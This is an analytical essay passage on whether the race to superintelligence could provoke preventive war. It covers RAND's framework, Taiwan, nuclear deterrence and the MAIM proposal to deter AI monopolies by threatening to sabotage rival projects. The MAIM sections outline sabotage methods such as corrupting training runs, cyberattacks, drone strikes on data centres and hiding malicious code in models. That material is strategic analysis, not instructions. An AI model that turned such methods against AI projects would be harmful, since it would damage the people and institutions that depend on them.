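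Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the declining state waits, the rival might give it all of the first period's value, which is 1. A war over the remaining nine periods would then be worth 0.05 × 9 − 1 = −0.55, so the declining state would give in rather than fight, and the rival would no longer have to offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the state fights now.

This war is wasteful. If it also costs the rival 1, each side expects 4 from fighting, but would get 5 from splitting the value of the ten periods evenly. However, both governments know that the split would require the rival to keep handing over half the value long after it had stopped needing to.

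A slower decline would be much less dangerous. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops by 0.05 in each period and reaches 0.05 only in the tenth. A war in the second period would then be worth 0.45 × 9 − 1 = 3.05. If the rival gives up everything at stake in the first period, waiting is worth 4.05, slightly more than fighting immediately. The same kind of offer works in every later period, so the declining state never does better by starting a war, even though it ends up as weak as it would after a faster decline.

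Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more damaging. If war does 6 units of damage to the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. Waiting is worth at least 0, even if the rival concedes nothing, so the state waits, though it may have to take orders from the rival for nine periods.

Its leaders might also fear that waiting will get them killed. Let *q* be the chance that the rival destroys their country anyway once it is able to, a loss of 6. If the rival concedes the first period, waiting is worth 1 − 6*q*. Fighting is worth −1, so the state fights when *q* is more than one third, even if that means nuclear war. If the rival concedes nothing, the threshold falls to one sixth. So when *q* is between one sixth and one third, a concession today can prevent a war even if nobody believes promises about the future.

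The illustration leaves out a great deal. Real leaders would not know the probabilities, and a nuclear war might do harm many times greater than the value of what is in dispute. The illustration also assumes that victory settles the dispute for good, though a real attack might only delay the rival's project. If the attacker loses 1 by fighting a conventional war and delays the project by one period, it gains at most 1 from the delay, so it ends up no better off. The declining state cannot spy on its rival or build its own AI, and the illustration assumes that the superintelligence always obeys its owners. It also makes war too likely, because in the conventional case the state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall from 50 per cent to anything below 44. If real governments were so quick to fight, preventive wars would be far more common.

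### RAND's four conditions

Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government on security, have tried to work out when leaders would choose to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) focus on the politics of AGI and leave technical forecasts to others. They apply a framework of variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

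**The expected shift in power.** Leaders are more likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to come quickly and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up, like the slowly declining state above.

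Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to expect a smaller shift. He argues that even a state with a huge lead in industry and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. If it made threats over something its target cared about enough, the target could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, the illustration's figure of 0.05 is much too pessimistic for the things a nuclear state values most, though that state might still lose disputes over marginal territory.

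**How well an attack would work.** An attacker could easily do a lot of damage and still fail to stop the project, because there are so many targets. Mueller's chapter in the same volume lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and the AI models themselves, as well as researchers and investors. Possible methods include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. If a data centre were bombed, a copy of the model stored elsewhere could survive, and so could the engineers' knowledge.

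The RAND researchers therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that the project doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whether or not it wins the race. Greater resilience should discourage attacks once the work is finished, but while it is under way, a frightened rival may decide to strike before the targets become harder to destroy.

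A state considering an attack has to weigh the risks of retaliation and escalation as well as the cost of the operation. A general nuclear war could bring about the fate that the attack was meant to prevent. Covert methods seem less risky, because a victim that can't identify its attacker will struggle to retaliate, whereas the source of a large missile strike would be obvious. The difficulty of identifying the attacker weakens deterrence against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination in particular, as noted in the introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

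**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government may fear a future war, or fear that its rival will become strong enough to make intolerable demands it can't refuse. This factor corresponds to *q* in the illustration. A government that expected its rival to get rich and otherwise leave it alone would have little reason to risk a war.

To attack a nuclear-armed state, leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was decisive and permanent, that it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy who wanted to destroy them, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would stay limited. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this at once, which is the best argument for RAND's low estimate. But leaders could hold all four beliefs without good evidence.

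Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, whereas the usual expectation is that the state that is behind will attack out of fear. Their finding fits Powell's theory, because a state with a monopoly is strong now and will be weaker once its rival catches up. Its leaders would also have seen what AGI can do, while the rival's leaders might still doubt the reports. The AGI might also make an attack more effective and retaliation less likely. If this is right, the people who control a narrowly aligned AI could be more dangerous than the people they exclude.

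Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a problem for people who advise governments, because a leader who understands how powerful AI may become is also more likely to think it worth going to war over. Keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive policy either, and they could still panic when they found out. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure to act but could also make leaders unwilling to take great risks.

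### The case that racing invites attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more worried. Some Americans argue for racing to superintelligence. Their case assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China or Russia should then do.

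A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require a way to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. So China and Russia should see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, and they might reasonably attack it before it was finished. Public statements alone would give them reason for alarm. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

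Katzke and Futerman argue that attacking the United States would not necessarily be suicidal for China, because the attack could be limited. It would only have to remove the American lead in AI, not defeat the country. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and hope that Washington would not risk losing an American city by responding with nuclear weapons.

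The illustration shows how much depends on this hope. Suppose the declining state loses 1 if a limited attack stays limited and 6 if it turns into a nuclear war, which happens with probability *r*. Attacking is worth 4 − 5*r*, and waiting is still worth at most 1, so the state attacks if *r* is below 60 per cent. If it would instead lose 60 in a nuclear war, six times the value of everything in dispute, it attacks only if *r* is below about 5 per cent. So leaders who think nuclear war would be nearly the worst thing that could happen to them need to be very confident that they can control escalation. They have little basis for such confidence. Ukraine has struck airfields deep inside Russia without suffering nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has tried the same against a nuclear superpower.

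According to Katzke and Futerman, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if one of three things is true:

- Its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is.
- It can keep the project secret.
- Its adversaries think that they can win the race themselves.

None of these helps the advocates of racing much. They assume governments are well informed, and a project needing enormous data centres would be hard to hide. The United States runs a real risk of losing if the adversaries have a real chance of winning.

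But the list leaves out the possibility that an adversary understands the danger and believes it is losing, yet is still too afraid of nuclear war to attack. Mutual fear has restrained nuclear states in other crises. Katzke and Futerman's argument about limited attacks is a reason to rely less on such restraint, but does not rule it out.

Adversaries might also prefer to let the leader continue. Mueller suggests that China could choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first because it expected to make better use of the technology. In that case it would want to steal the research, and bombing the laboratories would make that harder. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an American breakthrough look less like a new weapon for the US government.

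The argument also requires superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for anyone to catch up, but with enough warning for the rival to attack first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden jump, perhaps from a large improvement in algorithms, might catch China off guard, although such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

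Rendall and colleagues take a position between RAND and *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen one. This complacency might lead governments to neglect the danger of AI escaping human control, but it makes a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless, such as letting a company train an AI model.

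Their example on the other side is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. They think leaders might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion, rapidly improving itself or designing better successors. The crisis is fair evidence that leaders will accept terrible risks. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also had photographs of the Soviet missiles. Evidence of an intelligence explosion inside a rival's data centre would be much harder to get, and by the time it was convincing, it might be too late to attack.

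Experts disagree about whether a faster race would ease or worsen this problem. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Both views are plausible given Fearon's two causes of war, since a fast race leaves less time for bluffing and bad guesses about private information but also makes the shift in power more abrupt. Powell's arithmetic supports Brundage on this point, because a decline that was harmless when spread over ten periods caused a war when it happened in one.

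### The attack on China that never came

In a partly comparable case, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China could produce a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the deliberations in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), using declassified documents.

Kennedy considered a Chinese nuclear bomb intolerable. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the defence secretary a list of options ranging from sabotage and a blockade to conventional and nuclear air strikes. That July, Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

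Robert Johnson, a State Department official, studied the case for an attack and advised against it. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its government's survival was at stake. He also thought an attack would only gain time, and that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. He was right to worry about the intelligence, since American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, and they had misjudged China's progress in producing it.

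In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. They would seriously consider striking China's nuclear sites if the United States were already fighting China for another reason. Another approach to the Soviet Union failed, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The outcome fits RAND's framework well. The expected shift in power was slow, and China did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. An attack might have missed its targets and started another war with China only a decade after the Korean War. American leaders also had reason to think they could live with a nuclear-armed China. The case shows that when a president calls a development intolerable, his successor may still accept it.

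This case is a weaker guide to how states would act in a race to superintelligence, because the United States had close to 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1964 and did not expect China to take control of the world. *The Manhattan Trap* is about leaders who think they may lose everything. The restraint of a stronger state that expects to stay stronger is little evidence of what such leaders would do.

A case from 1969 is somewhat closer. After Soviet and Chinese forces fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb by then. The Soviet Union did not attack, despite its overwhelming nuclear superiority.

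States have carried out preventive attacks against weaker opponents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. This record suggests that an AI project in the United States or China would be much safer from open attack than the same project in a country without a nuclear deterrent.

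### What players do in AI race games

No historical case involves superintelligence, so some researchers have used role-playing games to simulate one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Four teams usually play key actors in the AI race, including governments such as those of the United States and China, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

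The technology firms generally ended up racing one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Axios reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

The result matters because players sometimes chose force even though no script required it and they had time to consider other options. But we can't use the findings to estimate the probability of war, because they come from the facilitators' experience of running the sessions rather than from a controlled experiment, and the players knew that nobody would die.

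The game's premise may also encourage attacks. Players know the game is about transformative AI, so they are unlikely to dismiss the technology as science fiction. They start with one of the beliefs that, according to RAND, make an attack more likely. The game's results are therefore better evidence of what leaders might do if they came to expect transformative AI than of whether they will expect it.

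Game theorists study the same problem with mathematical models instead of players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of these models to work out what each side in the race is most likely to do and what it would gain. The later models include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation, since winning is less attractive if the AI may harm the winner too. As in any such model, the result depends on the payoffs the modeller assumes, and a government that thought it could manage the dangers would still be tempted to race.

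### Taiwan

If fear of a rival's AI contributes to a war, Taiwan is the most likely place for it to start. American companies train their AI largely on chips made there, so a state that wanted to stop an American AI project could damage its chip supply without bombing the United States. China also already has another reason to fight there, because it claims Taiwan as its territory and has prepared for decades to take it by force.

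Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, but they do not predict that China would invade just to stop American AI. The American decision of 1964 suggests that a war begun for other reasons could still turn data centres that nobody would have bombed in peacetime into ordinary military targets. President Johnson's advisers would not start a war over China's bomb, but they were ready to consider attacking the nuclear sites if a war began for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or to weaken it.

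China may also think that the American AI industry would suffer more than its own if Taiwan's chip factories stopped working. American companies depend heavily on those factories, while the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that if China acquired AGI first, better targeting could help it disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But if several states had AGI, he guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. That should help Taiwan, which an invader can reach only by sea or air. It could also create a commitment problem, because if Chinese leaders expected the island to become harder to take each year, they would have a reason to invade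 sooner.

There are also strong reasons for doubt. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would stop new chips from arriving, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the United States were doubling its AI computing power every year, a year without new chips would still leave it with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. An attack would therefore work best years before superintelligence arrived, when leaders would have the least evidence that they needed to stop it. If they waited for clear proof of an intelligence explosion, the chips needed for it would probably already be in the United States.

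China also could not count on capturing Taiwan's chip factories in working order. They depend on foreign machines, specialised materials and experienced engineers, and someone could easily disable them during an invasion. China's own industries buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips for ordinary products. The United States has other sources of advanced chips that would become more useful over time, including factories in South Korea and a growing number at home.

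An invasion of Taiwan would be one of the largest military operations since the Second World War. RAND researchers who studied a possible war between China and the United States over the island warn that the US military must prepare for the risk of nuclear escalation. If the Chinese government wanted only to slow down American AI, it could choose a cyberattack or covert sabotage at far lower risk.

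AI is therefore more likely to affect when China decides to fight over Taiwan, or how far the war spreads, than to be the only reason for it. This would make the danger hard to measure, because Chinese leaders would have good reason to describe the war as a matter of national unity, and outsiders might never learn how much fear of American superintelligence had contributed to the decision.

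## The proposal to deter AI monopolies by threatening sabotage

A state that feared a rival's AI project might be able to sabotage it without starting a war. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would remain able to wreck the others' most advanced AI projects, and would threaten to do so if one of them tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. The threat should deter governments from trying, provided they all believe it.

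### How the threat would work

MAIM starts from the motive for preventive attack, a state's fear of what a much stronger rival would do to it. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They add that the rival might lose control of its own AI, and that even a country's allies would therefore have reason to worry about its project.

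The proposal's main example of a trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. AI that only helps human researchers would not count. A laboratory might have thousands of AIs designing the next generation, which would then design the one after. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close, while humans were supervising the work least.

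A government that saw a recursion coming would respond in steps:

1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. It launches cyberattacks that it makes little effort to hide.
4. It physically attacks data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. It threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

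Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is willing to go further. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, lists even more extreme steps. China might assassinate leading researchers, use small nuclear weapons against American AI infrastructure, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy electronics over a huge area. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to do these things than to use cyberattacks.

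Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the AI powers are already close to this position, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they would be hard to hide underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

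They also recommend making the threat more orderly by having governments explain which projects would provoke them, agree on the steps of escalation and allow inspections. They advise governments not to protect their data centres so heavily that a rival would think they were preparing a bid for dominance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the paper "a call to action", so its supporters clearly mean it as advice as well as a forecast. The forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI could be right even if the advice is bad, because the sabotage might lead to war.

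There is little evidence so far that the forecast is right. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, asks why nobody has yet seen such threats or sabotage, apart from export controls on chips. He leaves the question open. Covert sabotage could have gone unreported, but threats do not deter anyone if they are kept secret.

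Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These numbers are one researcher's judgement and depend heavily on what counts as sabotage. A reader who commented on the review thought China was about 95 per cent likely to use the milder methods but only 20 per cent likely to attack American territory directly.

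### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work quite differently:

| Question | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the other side see the forbidden act? | Yes, satellites and radars detect missiles within minutes | It can see large data centres, but not what the AI inside them can do |
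| Is the threshold clear? | Yes, a launch | No, companies automate research gradually |
| Can the other side carry out its threat? | Almost certainly, with missiles on submarines | Perhaps, but cyberattacks and air strikes can fail |
| Can the target recover? | Not for decades, if at all | Often, from saved copies and at other sites |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence at greater length and conclude that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further. He argues that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes preparing for a first strike a permanent policy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he would rather have the United States and China promise not to sabotage each other's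 AI and make their own harder to destroy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain the idea. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, although it is closer to prevention, because the rival may have no attack planned. They also say that the victim does not need to know who attacked it, because a government has less reason to spend billions on a project that someone is likely to sabotage. And they say MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

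This reply deals with some of the differences, but relying on sabotage would also tempt each side to act early, on poor evidence. A state with nuclear submarines can safely wait when a warning is unclear, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance by waiting. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller point out that whoever reaches superintelligence first could use it to block any further sabotage. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

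### Knowing when to act

Foreign analysts have no good way to measure a rival's AI, which is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. MIRI's Abecassis points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model can also improve a good deal after its main training, when engineers train it further or connect it to tools. A foreign government would be trying to judge all this from stolen documents and informants' reports.

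Hiding a project may also become easier. The reader who commented on Delaney's review estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could do it in an unmonitored building. The most advanced systems might still need enormous data centres, though, because developers usually use the savings to train larger ones.

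Even if its spies get good information, a state would still have to decide when a rival had gone too far. A laboratory might let AI do a third of its research one year and half the next, without any single step seeming to justify a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, with no moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, MAIM has no obvious trigger, but it is also much less necessary.

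Abecassis has the opposite worry, that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example, of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

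These examples are only partly reassuring. A government can easily avoid anything that might count as an attack on a power grid, because it has no everyday reason to do such things. But AI companies automate their research every day because it makes them money. If the threshold for sabotage is vague, a government would have to either restrain an important industry without knowing how much restraint is enough, or let the companies continue and risk sabotage.

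Inspections would make the threshold easier to enforce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections, and so would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary industry. He would draw the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, because foreign governments can see these much more easily. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a long time. Hendrycks and Khoja also think inspections could support earlier limits, so the disagreement is partly about whether inspections or a credible threat has to come first.

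### Would sabotage stop the project?

The RAND critics doubt that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM reply that only a few data centres are suitable for the most advanced training, so an attacker would not need to hit them all.

A recent war has shown how easily an attacker can damage a data centre. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon, quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that made up Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. *Iran's attacks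 on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes disruption to banking and payments.

Drones were enough to do this because the sites were close to Iran and not built to withstand a war. Most of the data centres that train American AI are thousands of miles from China. The attack also disrupted services that customers were using, which is easier than ending a research project.

Cyberattacks have similar limits. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can restore the last good version if someone corrupts it. Abecassis also discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran. It is the best-known case of software breaking machinery, but it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way, because they are spread over many sites with different equipment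 and operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed down but did not stop. He admits that this is a small sample.

Some kinds of sabotage don't destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The US military might then be afraid to rely on the model, even if the claim was false. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft seems much less likely than an air strike to start a war, though it would leave two governments with the dangerous model.

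Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined government to protect its AI project from sabotage by moving its data centres underground or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money that the government could otherwise spend on research, so the threat would slow the project even if nobody carried it out. A government that went ahead anyway and refused all inspection requests would also reveal its intentions.

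But sabotage that slows an AI project may not deter a government from pursuing it. The RAND critics point out that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or someone sabotages it, so it might as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that sole control of superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and the state loses the 1 it has invested if sabotage succeeds. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, racing is worth 10(1 − *s*) − *s* on average, so the state should race unless *s* is above about 91 per cent.

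The threat works better if the attacker adds a punishment. If the state lost 10 instead of 1 by failing, it would give up whenever *s* was above 50 per cent. Abecassis fears that MAIM would develop this way, with states going from sabotaging AI projects to attacking other things their rivals value, which would make war much more likely. Cautious leaders might, as he notes, give up sooner than the arithmetic implies, but leaders who feared domination might accept even worse odds.

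It would also help if the saboteur offered to stop its own project in return. If the state being sabotaged values that at 5, it should give up once *s* is above about 45 per cent, even with no added punishment. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage could help governments reach an agreement, but it also means that a government loses much of its leverage if it sabotages its rival while continuing its own project.

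MAIM also conflicts with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for strong security to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that a government wanting MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a government would find it hard to let Chinese military hackers in while keeping every criminal group out, and even harder to defend the policy to voters.

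### Could a strike on data centres stay limited?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments whether or not anyone had a policy of sabotage, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. MAIM could make nuclear war less likely if sabotage gave such a government a less drastic option, but it would make things worse if sabotage was itself likely to start a nuclear war.

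The best reason to expect restraint is that the victim would still have so much to lose. An attack on a remote data centre at night might kill very few people and leave the country's cities, government and nuclear forces untouched. Its leaders would have little reason to risk losing a city over a data centre. The victim could also sabotage the attacker's data centres, which would give angry politicians a less dangerous way to respond. If the attacker then offered to halt its own project, both sides could stop without either falling behind. India and Pakistan backed away from a wider war in 2025 even after India had hit bases that probably had nuclear roles.

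The best argument on the other side is that the same belief makes both China's threat and American retaliation credible. MAIM assumes that China would risk attacking the United States because it thinks superintelligence will decide whether its government survives. If American leaders believe the same, they will see an attack on their data centers as an attempt to take away their country's best protection, perhaps so that China can build superintelligence first.

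The victim also could not be sure whether an attack was nuclear. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to use its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles, which can reach the United States, for a strike that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A president might have ten minutes to decide whether missiles heading for a data centre in Texas carried nuclear warheads. Small drones launched from inside the United States would not be mistaken for a nuclear attack, but China would have to smuggle them in and would find it hard to hit many large sites at once.

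Even a cyberattack could escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation as successful deterrence, but that threat could also apply to an attack on American AI. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The armed forces and banks may use the same data centres as AI companies, so an attack meant to stop a training run could look like the start of a wider war.

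The United States did not respond to the Iranian strikes with nuclear weapons, but the strikes are weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond if another bombed data centres on its territory, which has never happened. Iran had no nuclear weapons, was already at war, and hit American property in other countries.

Theft and covert cyberattacks would probably not lead to war, since the great powers already do both to each other often. Conflict probably would not stay limited after missile strikes on American or Chinese soil, at least not reliably enough to base a policy on. So MAIM is likely to reduce the risk of nuclear war only if theft and cyberattacks can delay an AI project long enough for the two sides to negotiate. If they fail, a government that has publicly promised to escalate will be under pressure to use missiles. It could rule out missile strikes in advance, but its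 rival would then know that it only had to withstand theft and cyberattacks.

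## Using AI to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces

A state that could not stop its rival from building superintelligence could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, unless the rival's AI could find them all in advance, block the order to fire them or shoot them down in flight. In that case, a narrowly aligned AI could give one government power over all the others.

Strategists call an attack that destroys an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will make one possible. So do Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear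 Deterrence* (2026). He argues that such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold for the country with the best AI.

### Tracking submarines

Missile submarines can stay under water for months, in an ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it and ships add background noise. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

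AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor might register a steel hull, and a radar satellite might see a slight wake. None of these would be convincing alone, but software could detect that all three came from the same place. Pimpale would add satellites that scan the water with lasers (lidar), and underwater drones that follow a submarine once the satellites find it.

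Each of these tools has serious limits. Pimpale says lidar could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. The lidar that surveyors now use to map the seabed reaches only tens of metres. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and some would have to work in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

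The defender can also make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines near home, where they can guard them. In a footnote, Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that countries could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of foreign navies.

The Cold War offers some precedent for a temporary advantage. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never tracked them well enough for a splendid first strike. Tom Stefanick, in a recent study that Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. No government has publicly shown that it can track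 all of a rival's submarines, although one that could would keep it secret. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, so much of the system he describes does not yet exist.

### What it takes to destroy ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an AI-guided attack has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance against each submarine, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent, which leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one survives to retaliate. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To reduce the risk of retaliation to one in a hundred, the attacker would need a 99.9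 per cent chance against each submarine.

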